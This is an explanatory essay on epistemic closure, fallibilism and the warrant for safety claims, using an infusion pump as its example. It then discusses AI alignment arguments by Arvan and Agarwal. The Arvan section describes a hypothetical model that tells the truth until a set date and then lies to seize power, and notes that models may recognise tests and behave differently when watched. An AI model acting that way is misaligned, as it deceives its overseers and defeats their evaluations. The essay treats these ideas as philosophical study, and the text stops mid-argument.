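# Epistemic closure and the standard of warrant for safety claims

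## What does a claim of safety say, and what is epistemic closure?

A safety claim is a claim that a system will not cause some stated harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. Manufacturers make such claims about aircraft, drugs and medical devices, and regulators have to decide whether to accept them. Accepting one means ruling out many possible failures at once, more than anyone could list or check. Whether a person can be entitled to rule out so much is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. The question is hard because of epistemic closure, which is roughly the principle that if someone knows one thing and infers from it something that logically follows, they know that further thing too. Applied to safety claims, the principle implies that someone who cannot know that one particular lethal fault is absent does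 not know that the system is safe.

### An infusion pump and two claims about it

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Suppose a manufacturer has tested a model of pump and wants to sell it to hospitals. An engineer at the company is considering two statements about every pump of that model, and must decide which, if either, she can sign. One is absolute: "It will never give a fatal overdose." The other gives a rate: "It gives fewer than one fatal overdose in ten million uses."

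Here are five ways in which things might go wrong.

- A dosing error in the software: for one rare combination of body weight and drug strength, the program computes ten times the right dose.
- A keying mistake: a nurse types 50 where the prescription has 5, and the pump accepts the number.
- A stuck sensor: the part that measures the flow freezes at a low reading, and the pump speeds up to compensate.
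- A counterfeit chip: a supplier has passed off a copy of the motor controller that works normally for three years and then runs the motor at full speed, with fatal results.
- A test rig that passes everything: the bench on which the manufacturer tests its pumps reports a pass whatever pump is on it.

A safety claim's failure space is the set of all possible situations in which the claim is false, and an alternative is any one possibility within that space. Strictly, an alternative has to include the death. If a sensor sticks but an alert nurse stops the infusion, the absolute claim is still true. The broken rig kills nobody by itself, so it belongs in the failure space only together with some lethal defect that it let through. It is still worth listing because it would make the test record worthless as evidence against the other faults.

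The absolute claim covers every use, so a single fatal overdose contradicts it, no matter how many safe uses follow. The rate claim is about a long-run proportion, which can be low without being zero. Suppose the true rate is one fatal overdose in twenty million uses, which would make the rate claim true. The chance of at least one death in the first ten million uses is still about 39 per cent. At the same rate, the chance of a death within the first thousand uses is only about one in twenty thousand, so such a death would be strong evidence against the rate claim, but it would not contradict it.

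The rate claim therefore has the smaller failure space. If keying mistakes kill one patient in a hundred million uses, and nothing else kills anyone, the absolute claim is false but the rate claim is still true. If every pump contained a counterfeit chip that caused a death after three years of use once a day, both claims would be false, because there would be roughly one death in 1,100 uses.

### Truth, belief, justification, knowledge and warrant

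Truth depends on how things are, so the pump can be safe even if no one can show that it is. Belief is a state of mind, and epistemologists usually mean by it something firmer than a fair degree of confidence, close to a commitment. If the engineer thinks the absolute claim is probably true but does not regard the matter as settled, she does not believe it in this sense. Justification concerns what the belief is based on. Someone who believes for no reason that a coin will land tails has an unjustified belief, even if the coin does land tails. A person can also have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. If the engineer has sound test reports but trusts the pump because of her horoscope, the evidence supports the claim but her belief in it is still unjustified.

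The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, on which knowledge is justified true belief. Few epistemologists now think these three conditions are enough. Edmund Gettier published the best-known counterexamples in 1963, but the Indian philosopher Dharmottara gave one around the year 770. In his example, people looking for water on a hot day see a mirage, walk to the spot, and by luck find water there under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was true and justified, but it was not knowledge. The engineer would be in a similar position if the rig passed every pump, she had no reason to suspect it, and the pumps happened to be flawless when they could easily have been defective. Her belief that they were safe would be justified and true, but she would have read the same reports if they had been lethal.

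Many epistemologists conclude that knowledge must exclude luck of this kind. Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa each defend a condition they call "safety". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* summarises it, a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Piller observes in *Beware of Safety* that the everyday and philosophical kinds of safety both mean that things will not easily go wrong, whether the thing to avoid is injury or error. Using the same word for both is confusing when discussing machines, because in the case of the broken rig the pump is safe but the engineer's belief about it is not. From here on, this report uses "safety" only for systems and calls the epistemologists' condition *safe indication*, which means that, given the present evidence, the claim could not easily have been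 false.

Williamson holds that one should assert only what one knows, which would make knowledge the standard for the engineer's signature too. That is a demanding standard, and other philosophers would accept a weaker one. While the question remains open, the broader word *warrant* is useful. It means whatever entitles a person to believe or assert a claim, and it may fall short of knowledge and of certainty. Not everyone uses the word this way. In *Epistemic Closure*, a survey of the debate, Marc Alspector-Kelly reserves "warrant" for ways of knowing, and he complains that much of the literature uses it for justification, or something close to it, without separating the two debates.

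### Fallibilism and its opposite

The engineer's evidence consists of test reports, inspections and a supplier's certificates. She could have all of this evidence even if the pumps contained counterfeit chips. Fallibilism is the view that a belief can be warranted even when the evidence does not exclude every alternative, so she may still have a warrant. Infallibilists deny this and hold that evidence warrants the absolute claim only if nobody could have that evidence about a pump that will kill.

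Philosophers also use "fallibilism", a term that comes from the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for a related thesis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* defines it as the thesis that no belief ever has conclusive justification, so that a rational doubt always remains possible. This thesis is about how good evidence can be, whereas the definition above is about how good it must be. Someone could agree that evidence is never conclusive and still insist on conclusive evidence, but this would lead to scepticism, the denial that anybody knows or justifiably believes much. Almost all contemporary epistemologists call themselves fallibilists, and most of them hope to avoid denying that people have knowledge. Salow (2026), in *Skepticism and Fallibilism*, a review of Jonathan Kvanvig's book of that name, remarks that scepticism has few contemporary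 defenders.

A fallible belief may be true, very well supported and held without doubt, but it lacks a guarantee of truth. Norton (2025) argues in *Inductive Fallibilism* that we may hold true beliefs about contingent matters, those that could have been otherwise, but cannot be certain they are true because our only means of checking are fallible. He concludes that full knowledge of such matters, which requires truth, is an ideal that nobody can confirm having reached. On that view, the engineer might know that her pump is safe, but neither she nor the regulator could ever establish that she knows it.

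### The closure principle

One claim, *p*, entails another, *q*, when it is impossible for *p* to be true and *q* false. Mathematicians call a set closed under a relation if its members bear that relation only to members of the set. The set of true claims is closed under entailment because truths entail only truths, but the set of false claims is not, since a falsehood can entail a truth. Epistemic closure is the corresponding idea about the set of things a person knows.

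The simplest version of epistemic closure, that someone who knows *p* also knows any *q* that *p* entails, is plainly wrong. Every theorem of logic follows from any proposition, so the engineer would know all of them, including those she could not understand. Knowing something requires believing it, and people often fail to see what their knowledge entails.

Suppose, then, that she also knows that *p* entails *q*. This is still too little. A person may know that she has ten fingers, and know that if so their number is not prime, and never bother to put the two together. Or she may believe *q* on the word of an astrologer. She may also reason badly about the entailment itself; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* (2001) imagines someone who accepts that *p* entails *q* because she thinks that everything entails everything. A version with the necessary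 qualifications, which that entry adopts, is this:

> If someone knows *p*, and believes *q* because she knows that *p* entails *q*, then she knows *q*.

Alspector-Kelly tightens the principle in two ways. First, the believer must see for herself how *q* follows, because she could learn from a logician that it does without understanding why. Second, the whole condition must hold at one moment, because a person might lose her knowledge of the premise during a long deduction. He also takes the principle to be a necessary truth, so exceptions must be impossible, not just absent.

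A parallel principle seems to hold for justified belief. If someone justifiably believes *p*, and believes *q* because she sees that *p* entails *q*, then she justifiably believes *q*. This principle needs its own defence because, as Steven Hales pointed out, one cannot infer the closure of justification from the closure of knowledge merely because justification is a part of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* illustrates the fallacy with a glee club, which can be loud even if none of its singers is.

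Most philosophers find closure obvious. The engineer reads in a pump's log that it delivered 12 millilitres overnight, and she infers that it delivered more than 10. If she knows the first, it is hard to see how she could fail to know the second, since she sees that the first cannot be true unless the second is. Deduction would be a poor tool if a reasoner could start from knowledge, make no mistakes and still reach a conclusion she did not know. Denying closure would also allow someone to say, "I know that this pump will never give a fatal overdose, but I don't know that it has no chip that will cause one," which sounds close to absurd. Richard Feldman called the idea that no version of closure is true "one of the least plausible ideas to come down the philosophical pike". According to Alspector-Kelly, the intuition that closure is true remains the most influential consideration in its favour,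 and even those who reject the principle admit the intuition's force. Most arguments for closure are replies to people who deny it.

So far each inference has had a single premise. Multi-premise closure is the stronger principle that if someone knows several things, and believes *q* because she sees that together they entail it, then she knows *q*. A safety engineer needs a principle like this whenever she builds a claim from its parts, because single-premise closure does not license that step. For example, she investigates the software, the keypad, the sensor, the chip and the rig one after another, and concludes that all are in order.

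The stronger principle has a difficulty that the weaker one lacks, though it seems just as natural. If knowledge or justification tolerates some small risk of error, those risks accumulate across premises. Suppose a hazard analysis lists a thousand independent faults, and an engineer is 99.9 per cent sure that each is absent. The probability that all thousand are absent is then only about 37 per cent. Even certainty that every listed fault is absent would not establish the absolute claim without the further premise that the list is complete.

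### From one unexcluded fault to the whole claim

Inferring a safety claim from its component claims takes many premises, but inferring one of its consequences takes only the safety claim itself. An absolute safety claim entails the absence of each particular lethal fault, so single-premise closure is enough to raise an objection to the engineer's claim. *Safe* is the claim that the pump will never give a fatal overdose. *No Bad Chip* is the claim that no pump contains a chip that will work normally for three years and then cause a fatal overdose. The argument goes as follows.

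1. *Safe* entails *No Bad Chip*, since a bad chip is by definition one that causes a fatal overdose.
2. The engineer sees this, and believes *No Bad Chip* because of it.
3. By closure, if she knows *Safe*, she knows *No Bad Chip*.
4. She does not know *No Bad Chip*. The model is one year old, and a bad chip would have passed every test so far.
5. Therefore she does not know *Safe*.

The last step uses the contrapositive of closure. "If A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", so closure can be used to deny knowledge as well as to extend it. The engineer cannot avoid this result by declining to draw the inference. If she cannot know *No Bad Chip* on her present evidence, and drawing the inference would not destroy any knowledge she had of *Safe*, then by closure she did not know *Safe* before she drew it. People behave as if they accept this. Alspector-Kelly mentions the familiar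 experience of noticing what a belief implies and then giving up the belief instead of accepting the implication.

The rate claim only partly avoids the problem. It can be true if one pump has a bad chip, provided hospitals use the model often enough, but not if every pump has one. If the engineer sees this and cannot know that the supplier did not cheat on the whole order, she does not know the rate claim either.

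If we ask for justified belief instead of knowledge, the argument keeps its form, but step 4 becomes easier to challenge. Figures showing that counterfeit parts are very rare might justify her in believing *No Bad Chip* even if they aren't enough for her to know it. Alspector-Kelly makes the same point about someone who believes her lottery ticket will lose.

The argument works equally well with any lethal fault that the engineer can describe but cannot know to be absent. Sceptics reach a far more general conclusion by replacing the chip with the possibility that one is a brain in a vat, fed with artificial experiences. Step 1 is true by definition, and step 2 describes an engineer who is paying attention. Anyone who wants to maintain that she knows *Safe* must therefore either explain how she can know *No Bad Chip* or reject closure, as a minority of philosophers do.

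## Must every way of being wrong be ruled out first?

The argument about the counterfeit chip seems to set an impossible condition: the engineer must rule out everything that could make the pump unsafe before she may sign the claim that it is safe. To state the case for that condition generally, let evidence *exclude* a failure when nobody could have that evidence if the failure were present.

1. If the absolute safety claim is true, every failure in its failure space is absent.
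2. For any real system, there is at least one such failure that the evidence does not exclude.
3. If a person's evidence does not exclude a failure, she does not know that it is absent.
4. By closure, if she knows the safety claim and infers from it that a certain failure is absent, she knows that this failure is absent.
5. Therefore nobody knows an absolute safety claim about a real system.

Neither the argument about the chip nor the usual sceptical argument, as Beebe and Monaghan set it out in *Epistemic Closure in Folk Epistemology*, has a separate premise about what the evidence excludes. Leaving that premise out hides the step from "the evidence does not exclude a bad chip" to "she does not know that there is no bad chip". The second claim also depends on what knowledge requires, so a person could accept the first and reject the second.

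### Where the argument can be challenged

Premise 1 is true by definition, but it does not cover the test rig, since a manufacturer with a broken rig may still make perfect pumps. Closure therefore does not let the sceptic infer "you do not know that the pump is safe" from "you cannot rule out a broken rig". To draw that conclusion, the sceptic needs a separate principle about how good evidence has to be.

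Premise 2 looks secure. Opening a chip to examine its circuits destroys it, so the engineer can open only a sample. She could X-ray every chip instead, but she would then depend on the X-ray machine and on whoever reads the images. *Safe* also covers future uses, and nothing she learns today rules out what a nurse may type next year.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which applies infallibilism to a single failure. Fallibilists reject it in several ways. Some hold that people are entitled to dismiss sceptical hypotheses without any evidence against them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on scepticism. Others appeal to safe indication. Suppose the supply chain is so tightly controlled that a bad chip could not easily have reached the factory. If the engineer's reports safely indicate that the pump is safe, they also safely indicate everything that follows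 from its being safe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows in its entry on closure. She could then know that there is no bad chip, even though she would have read the same reports if there had been one.

A minority rejects closure, and premise 4 with it, but that may not be enough to stop the sceptic. *Epistemic closure skepticism and defeasibility* argues that the sceptic can rely on weaker principles than closure, but also that one of the principles the sceptic would need is false.

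### Klein on the order of warrant

Robert Nozick, who rejected closure, thought that the sceptic would be right if knowledge were closed. Many philosophers have agreed with him on this, but *The Default View of Perceptual Reasons* lists Peter Klein among the exceptions. Klein accepts closure but denies that it requires anyone to rule out the alternatives beforehand.

His point, which he develops in an earlier version of the scepticism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that closure concerns which beliefs a person is justified in holding and leaves open the order in which she came by the justification. The engineer might reach *Safe* and *No Bad Chip* by any of three routes:

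- She justifies *Safe* and then infers *No Bad Chip* from it.
- One body of evidence supports both claims, and neither depends on the other.
- She has to justify *No Bad Chip* before anything can justify *Safe*.

Closure can hold on all of these routes, but only the last requires the engineer to rule out the chip first. Ordinary inferences often follow the first route. For example, when she reads in the log that the pump delivered 12 millilitres, she does not first establish that it delivered more than 10.

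Klein adds that the sceptic risks begging the question. The sceptic has to show that the engineer lacks justification for *No Bad Chip*. But if she is justified in believing *Safe*, she has an excellent reason to believe *No Bad Chip*, since *Safe* entails it. To remove that reason, the sceptic must first show that she is not justified in believing *Safe*, which was supposed to be the conclusion of the sceptic's argument.

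The reply answers the general argument for checking everything first, but it is less helpful with the chip. The engineer tested only pumps too new for a bad chip to have caused a fault. It is hard to see how those tests could support a claim about the pump's fourth year unless she already had some reason to think its parts would keep behaving the same way. If that is right, her evidence puts her on the last route, regardless of what closure permits.

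A related worry concerns knowledge that is too easy to acquire. Suppose the rig passes a pump, and the engineer concludes that the pump is sound and notes that the rig was right. After a thousand pumps she concludes that the rig is accurate. Something is wrong with this reasoning, because she has never checked the rig against anything else. Melchior's *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism* describes three options. If people can learn from a source without first knowing that it is reliable, they can apparently learn that it is reliable from its own output. If they cannot, they need another source to establish that the first is reliable, and so on, which threatens scepticism. The third option is that they can learn from the source but cannot learn from its output that it is reliable, which means giving up closure. Klein wants to keep closure and avoid scepticism, so he has to explain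 why the first option is less bad than it looks.

### What infallibilism would demand of the pump

An infallibilist doesn't need closure, and can use the possibility of a broken rig in the argument. Klein's entry separately discusses a Cartesian form of scepticism that rests on what he calls the "Eliminate All Doubt" principle. Roughly, a belief is justified on this principle only if the believer can eliminate every ground for doubting it. A lethal chip is a ground for doubt because it would make *Safe* false. A broken rig is one too, because it would undermine the evidence even if all the pumps were sound. Klein claims that this principle entails the one behind the modern argument, and *Klein on the Unity of Cartesian and Contemporary Skepticism* (Olsson 2008) examines that claim. The reasoning is easy to follow in the pump case, since anyone who has eliminated every ground for doubting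 *Safe* has also eliminated every possibility that contradicts it.

To meet this standard, the engineer would have to remove every doubt about the software, the chips, the sensors and the rig. She would also have to guarantee how nurses will behave for as long as hospitals use the pump, and more money would not help her do that. No record of past uses entails either the absolute claim or the rate claim.

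So infallibilism implies that nobody has a warrant for calling a pump safe, whether the company tested it for an afternoon or for ten years. An infallibilist can soften this by letting the engineer sign a different statement, such as "On our evidence, *Safe* is very probable." The regulator could then still prefer the pump that was tested for longer. But the regulator would be relying on fallible evidence, and the dispute with the fallibilist would mostly be about how to word the statement.

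Formal learning theory, the mathematical study of methods for reaching true conclusions from data, gives another reason not to wait until every alternative is excluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* compares two people who want to know whether all ravens are black. One believes they are until she sees a raven of another colour. She ends with the right answer and keeps it, whatever the ravens are like. The other won't decide while any ravens remain unseen, and if all ravens are black she never arrives at the truth. The first method has a drawback for the pump, though, because it corrects mistakes through counterexamples, and here a counterexample is a patient's death. Someone using the method also can't tell from it when she has stopped being wrong.

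### Arvan: honest until a given date

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, has made an argument of this kind about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. He published it in the journal *AI & Society* and summarised it for general readers in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025). He challenges the claim that a model is *aligned*, meaning that it behaves as human values require.

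Arvan argues that researchers can observe a model in only a tiny fraction of the conditions it could meet, because users can type practically anything and people can put the model to work almost anywhere. Researchers cannot safely create some of the conditions that matter most, such as giving the model real control over critical infrastructure. He then compares two rules that a model might have learned. The first is to tell humans the truth, and the second is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Every observation made before that date fits both rules equally well. The date has now passed without any such seizure of power, but a sceptic can choose any of infinitely many later dates. Arvan argues that looking inside the model does not help, because researchers have to interpret its internal workings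 from observations that are also finite.

The argument draws on three older puzzles, which Yablo's (2011) lecture handout *The Kripkenstein Paradox* presents together. David Hume asked why the future should resemble the past. Nelson Goodman asked which resemblance to expect. He defined an emerald as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but assuming that all emeralds are green leads to different predictions about those not examined before the date than assuming that all are grue. Saul Kripke, in his reading of Wittgenstein, asked what makes it the case that a speaker means green by "green" and not grue. Arvan's time-limited rule resembles grue, and his question about which rule a model has really learned is close to Kripke's.

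The obvious objection is that the argument proves too much. Every apple that has ever fallen fits the theory that gravity will continue forever, but it also fits countless theories on which gravity stops next year, the year after, or at some later date. If fitting the same data made rival theories equally warranted, nobody would be warranted in believing that apples will fall next year. A developer can't learn anything specific to language models from a theory of warrant with that result.

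Someone on Arvan's side can answer that trained models differ from gravity. We are used to assuming that simple explanations of nature are right, but we don't assume this about trained models, because training can produce complicated behaviour that nobody intended and the conditions a model works in keep changing. Arvan also observes that models can recognise tests and adjust their answers to satisfy the examiners. Unlike gravity, a model with bad goals would have a motive to behave well for the time being.

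This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument. The original proof applied to any finite body of evidence, while the new argument depends on facts about how training works, which people can investigate. It is also disputed whether learners should favour simple hypotheses at all. An "Occam algorithm" is a learning procedure that looks for a short hypothesis to fit its data. It can work because there are few short hypotheses, so a badly wrong one is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. Daniel Herrmann has argued that this gives no reason to prefer simplicity, since procedures that favour complex hypotheses could do equally well. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that he omits features of the method that rule out such procedures. Even a successful defence of simplicity here would not refute Arvan, because results of this type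 cover new cases from the same source as the sample, and he worries about a situation unlike anything in the sample.

Many rules fit the data, so the data do not establish which rule is correct. This excludes certainty, but a fallibilist can accept that and still claim warrant. To threaten warrant, Arvan needs the stronger claim, which he does make, that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment because there are infinitely more misaligned rules. But the number of rules does not determine their probabilities. Probability cannot be divided equally among infinitely many rules, since any equal share above zero would add up to more than one. Suppose instead that we assign a probability of one half to permanent honesty, a quarter to the rule that turns dishonest on day one, an eighth to the rule that turns dishonest on day two, and so on. There are still infinitely many dishonest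 rules, yet after ten honest days permanent honesty has a probability of about 99.9 per cent. If we put almost all of the dishonest half on rules that turn dishonest ten years from now, the same ten days barely change the probability of permanent honesty. How strongly honest behaviour supports permanent honesty therefore depends on the starting probabilities.

The count may not even favour Arvan. For every date there is also a harmless rule, such as always being honest but switching to American spelling on that day. A comment in the online discussion *dissolving the problem of induction* mentions a way of counting that favours simple hypotheses because they have more "look-alikes" (versions that amount to the same thing).

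Arvan recommends that we treat AI systems as we treat one another, with policing and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But his reasons for expecting deterrence to work must come from a finite record of cases, so he too has to accept that finite evidence can warrant something. His point is still strong for particular conditions, because nobody has observed how a model behaves when it holds real power, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one.

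### Agarwal's trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment*, a preprint by the independent researcher Ayushi Agarwal (2026), uses mathematics to reach a similar-sounding conclusion. It considers procedures that examine an AI system and return a verdict of "aligned" or "unaligned". A procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it certifies every aligned one, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that over an unbounded range of inputs, a procedure can have any two of these properties but never all three.

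Part of the argument concerns computation. Checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. For systems that can run any computation, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm, however slow, can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to current language models, because they have a fixed input limit and finite numerical precision.

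The other part concerns testing, which Agarwal illustrates with a simple example. Each system takes a number from 0 to 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above the system's threshold, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the range, so its threshold can be at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 outputs 1 on 96 per cent of the range and is aligned, while one with a threshold of 0.06 does so on only 94 per cent and is not. The two systems differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.

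Suppose a tester tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Both systems output 1 every time, so the tester must either pass both and certify a misaligned system, or fail both and reject an aligned one. More tests narrow the range of aligned systems that a sound tester must reject, but they don't eliminate it. *n* tests divide the inputs into *n* + 1 stretches, at least one of which is at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that stretch, a sound tester must reject every aligned system in one half of it, a band at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. That minimum is 0.05 for nine tests and 0.0005 for 999.

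The example is weaker than it looks, because the bound assumes that the boundary falls where the tester did not look. This tester knows that the boundary is 0.05, so a single test there separates the two systems: one outputs 1 and the other 0. The only aligned system that the test would wrongly fail is one set at exactly 0.05. Someone who could read the program would not need the test, because the program contains the threshold. One test can be enough here because the tester knows the form of the system. When the form is unknown, one well-chosen input reveals little about how the system handles other inputs, and Agarwal's point holds for anyone who can see only the outputs.

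The proof assumes that a tractable procedure can examine a system only by trying inputs, but Agarwal's own experiment uses interval bound propagation, which does more. This method uses the numbers inside a network to calculate a guaranteed lower limit on its output over a whole region, so it covers infinitely many inputs at once. On a small trained network, it certified up to 49 per cent of the region where the requirement applied, and was inconclusive on larger portions, from 64 per cent upwards. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma, but it may only show that the method's limits are rough. The network scored 95 per cent on a grid of test points, so it may not have met the requirement everywhere in the region, in which case withholding the certificate was correct.

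Even if the trilemma is granted in full, it leaves open whether someone can be warranted in calling a system aligned. It rules out a fast procedure that gets every case right. A sound and fast procedure may still certify some systems, and an engineer can rely on its certificates even if it rejects other aligned systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also start from Rice's theorem, and point out that developers can still build provably aligned systems by combining operations from a finite set already proved aligned. But there can be no general test for systems that somebody else has built in an arbitrary way.

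Agarwal's practical advice, which is milder than the preprint's title, is that anyone who makes a safety claim should state which of the three properties they have given up and what the remaining guarantee does and does not cover. On this account, current methods such as benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, give up soundness and offer statistical assurance instead. Whether such assurance is enough depends on the standard of warrant, which cannot be derived from a theorem about computation.

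### What a formal proof excludes

Both arguments are most persuasive about testing, but engineers have another way to exclude failures. In 1994 an error in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost 475 million dollars. Testing could never have covered every case. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ pairs of numbers in the standard 64-bit format, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need far longer than the age of the universe. Intel turned to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets a specification. Agarwal gives the simpler example of a program that sorts lists. We trust it because someone has proved that its output is always in order, not because it has sorted many lists correctly.

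The same technique could deal with the dosing error in the infusion pump. The engineer specifies that, for every body weight and drug strength the pump accepts, the computed dose must not exceed the maximum in the hospital's table. She then proves that the program meets this specification. The proof covers every combination, including the rare one that would have produced ten times the right dose, so it comes as close as an engineer can to satisfying the infallibilist.

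But the proof is about a mathematical model of the program, not the physical pump attached to the patient. As Agarwal notes, it supports a claim about the deployed system only if that system matches what was verified and the specification matches what people need. A misprint in the table could make the program deliver a fatal dose, a counterfeit controller could run the motor at full speed whatever the program computes, or a nurse could enter the wrong weight. None of these would contradict the theorem, which is that the dose will stay within the table's limits if the pump is as the model describes it. The engineer can be almost certain of that conditional, but to conclude anything about real pumps she also needs to know that the model describes them, and for that she must go back to her inspections, her test reports and the supplier's certificates.

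## Can a safety claim be warranted when one of its consequences is not?

If the engineer cannot know *No Bad Chip*, closure implies that she does not know *Safe* either. The philosophers Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick avoid this result by rejecting closure. On each of their theories of knowledge, she could know that the pump is safe without knowing that it has no bad chip. Other philosophers keep closure but deny that she gains any reason to believe *No Bad Chip* by inferring it from *Safe*. On their view, she needs a reason from another source, and her tests can support *Safe* only as far as that reason allows.

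### The zebra and the painted mule

The best-known case against closure comes from Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970). A father at the zoo tells his son that the animals in a pen marked "Zebras" are zebras. Most people would say that he knows this. If they are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has disguised as zebras. But he has not asked the keepers or examined the animals closely, and disguised mules would have stripes too. Dretske concludes that the father knows the animals are zebras but does not know that they are not disguised mules. Dretske grants that such a fraud is very unlikely, but he thinks that knowing it is unlikely falls short of knowing that it has not happened.

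Dretske tries to make this less strange by comparing knowledge with explanation. In his example, the clash between his pink living-room walls and his green couch explains why he painted the walls green. If he painted them green, then he did not paint them white and shine green lights on them, but the clash does not explain why he didn't do that. An explanation works within a limited range of alternatives, and Dretske thinks that knowledge does too. He admits that this is a weak form of argument. It will persuade only those who already suspect that knowledge resembles explanation in this respect. Gail Stine (1976) also dismisses the disguised mule as irrelevant, but she keeps closure.

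The example itself is open to dispute. Jonathan Vogel argues that even the strongest apparent counterexamples to closure fail on inspection. The father has evidence beyond the animals' stripes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) reports that Duncan Pritchard credits an ordinary visitor with knowing that disguising mules would be expensive for a zoo, bring no comparable benefit and be easy to unmask. If this is enough for knowledge, the father knows both that the animals are zebras and that they are not disguised mules, and closure survives. The engineer has weaker grounds for ruling out a counterfeit chip, because selling counterfeits is profitable and this one passes every test.

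### How closure fails, step by step

Besides giving the zebra example, Dretske held that knowledge requires a *conclusive reason*, one that a person would not have if the belief were false. In *Epistemic Closure and Skepticism*, Barker and Adams (2010) quote his motive, which was that a person with a 99.99 per cent chance of losing a lottery does not know that she will lose, and that nobody can learn something from an informant who might say it even if it were false.

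Nozick's condition, which philosophers call *sensitivity*, is that if the claim were false, the person would not believe it. But suppose a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Yet she surely knows he is well when she is looking at him. Nozick therefore revised the condition to say that if the claim were false, the person would not believe it *by the same method*. The grandmother meets this condition because if she saw her grandson when he was ill, he would look ill. Alspector-Kelly points out that with this change the two conditions give the same verdicts in the cases that matter here, so "sensitivity" can cover both.

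To apply the condition to the zoo case, we imagine the situations where the claim is false that are most like the actual one, and ask what the person would believe in them.

1. If the animals were not zebras, the pen would be empty or hold some other ordinary animal. The father would not see anything like a zebra, so his belief that they are zebras is sensitive.
2. He infers from this belief that they are not disguised mules.
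3. If that conclusion were false, the pen would hold disguised mules. He would see stripes, believe that he was looking at zebras, and draw the same inference. His belief that they are not disguised mules is therefore insensitive.
4. So he can know that they are zebras, but he does not know that they are not disguised mules, although he correctly deduced it.

The condition gives different results because the two claims would be false in different situations. The claim that the animals are zebras could most easily be false in some everyday way that the father would notice. But the claim that they are not disguised mules can be false only if they are disguised mules, and the disguise would prevent him from noticing.

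The pump example has the same structure if we leave aside what nurses may do. Suppose the supply chain is so tightly controlled that a bad chip is much more far-fetched than a software error or a stuck sensor, and that the engineer's tests would have revealed either of those faults. If the pump had been unsafe, one of those two faults would have been the cause and she would have read different reports, so her belief in *Safe* is sensitive. Her belief in *No Bad Chip* is not sensitive, because she would have read the same reports even if there had been a bad chip.

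This result depends on a fact about the supplier that her tests do not reveal. If counterfeits get into the factory as easily as sensors stick, a bad chip is one of the most likely ways for the pump to be unsafe, and she does not know *Safe* either.

Sensitivity also causes trouble for claims about things nobody is watching. Vogel's example is a glass of lemonade with ice cubes, left on a patio for four hours at 95 degrees Fahrenheit. The person who left it knows that the ice has melted. But if the ice had not melted, perhaps because someone had moved the glass to a fridge, she would still believe that it had. *Safe* covers years of use that have not happened yet. If a nurse were to make a fatal keying mistake next year, the engineer would have the same reports today. Applied strictly, sensitivity therefore rules out the engineer's knowing the absolute claim, whether or not anyone mentions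 chips.

### What it costs to give up closure

Keith DeRose calls statements such as "I know that I have hands, but I don't know that I am not a handless brain in a vat" *abominable conjunctions*. Anyone who rejects closure must accept that some of them are true. Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, agrees that they sound ridiculous but denies that this makes them false. "The refrigerator is empty, but has lots of things in it" also sounds ridiculous, yet it is true of a refrigerator that contains only air, since air consists of many molecules. The speaker is just counting molecules, which nobody does when talking about refrigerators.

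Alspector-Kelly offers a different explanation. He and his wife read in a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour, and she goes for coffee. While she is away, he wonders whether the timetable has changed, and a ticket agent assures him it hasn't. He can now say, without sounding odd, that his wife knows when the train leaves but doesn't know that the timetable is unchanged. But nobody can comfortably say this about herself. In the same way, a regulator who had investigated the supplier might say that the engineer knows *Safe* but not *No Bad Chip*. This helps philosophers who reject closure more than it helps manufacturers, because the engineer speaks for herself when she signs. If she signed *Safe* and added that she didn't know whether the chips would kill someone, no regulator would accept the certificate.

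Another problem concerns the simplest inferences. *Safe* entails *No Bad Chip*, so adding *No Bad Chip* to *Safe* rules out nothing more, and *Safe* is logically equivalent to "*Safe* and *No Bad Chip*". This equivalence leads to the following argument.

1. The engineer knows *Safe*.
2. Someone who knows a claim can also know any claim that she sees to be equivalent to it. So the engineer can know "*Safe* and *No Bad Chip*".
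3. Someone who knows "*p* and *q*" can know *q*. So the engineer can know *No Bad Chip*.

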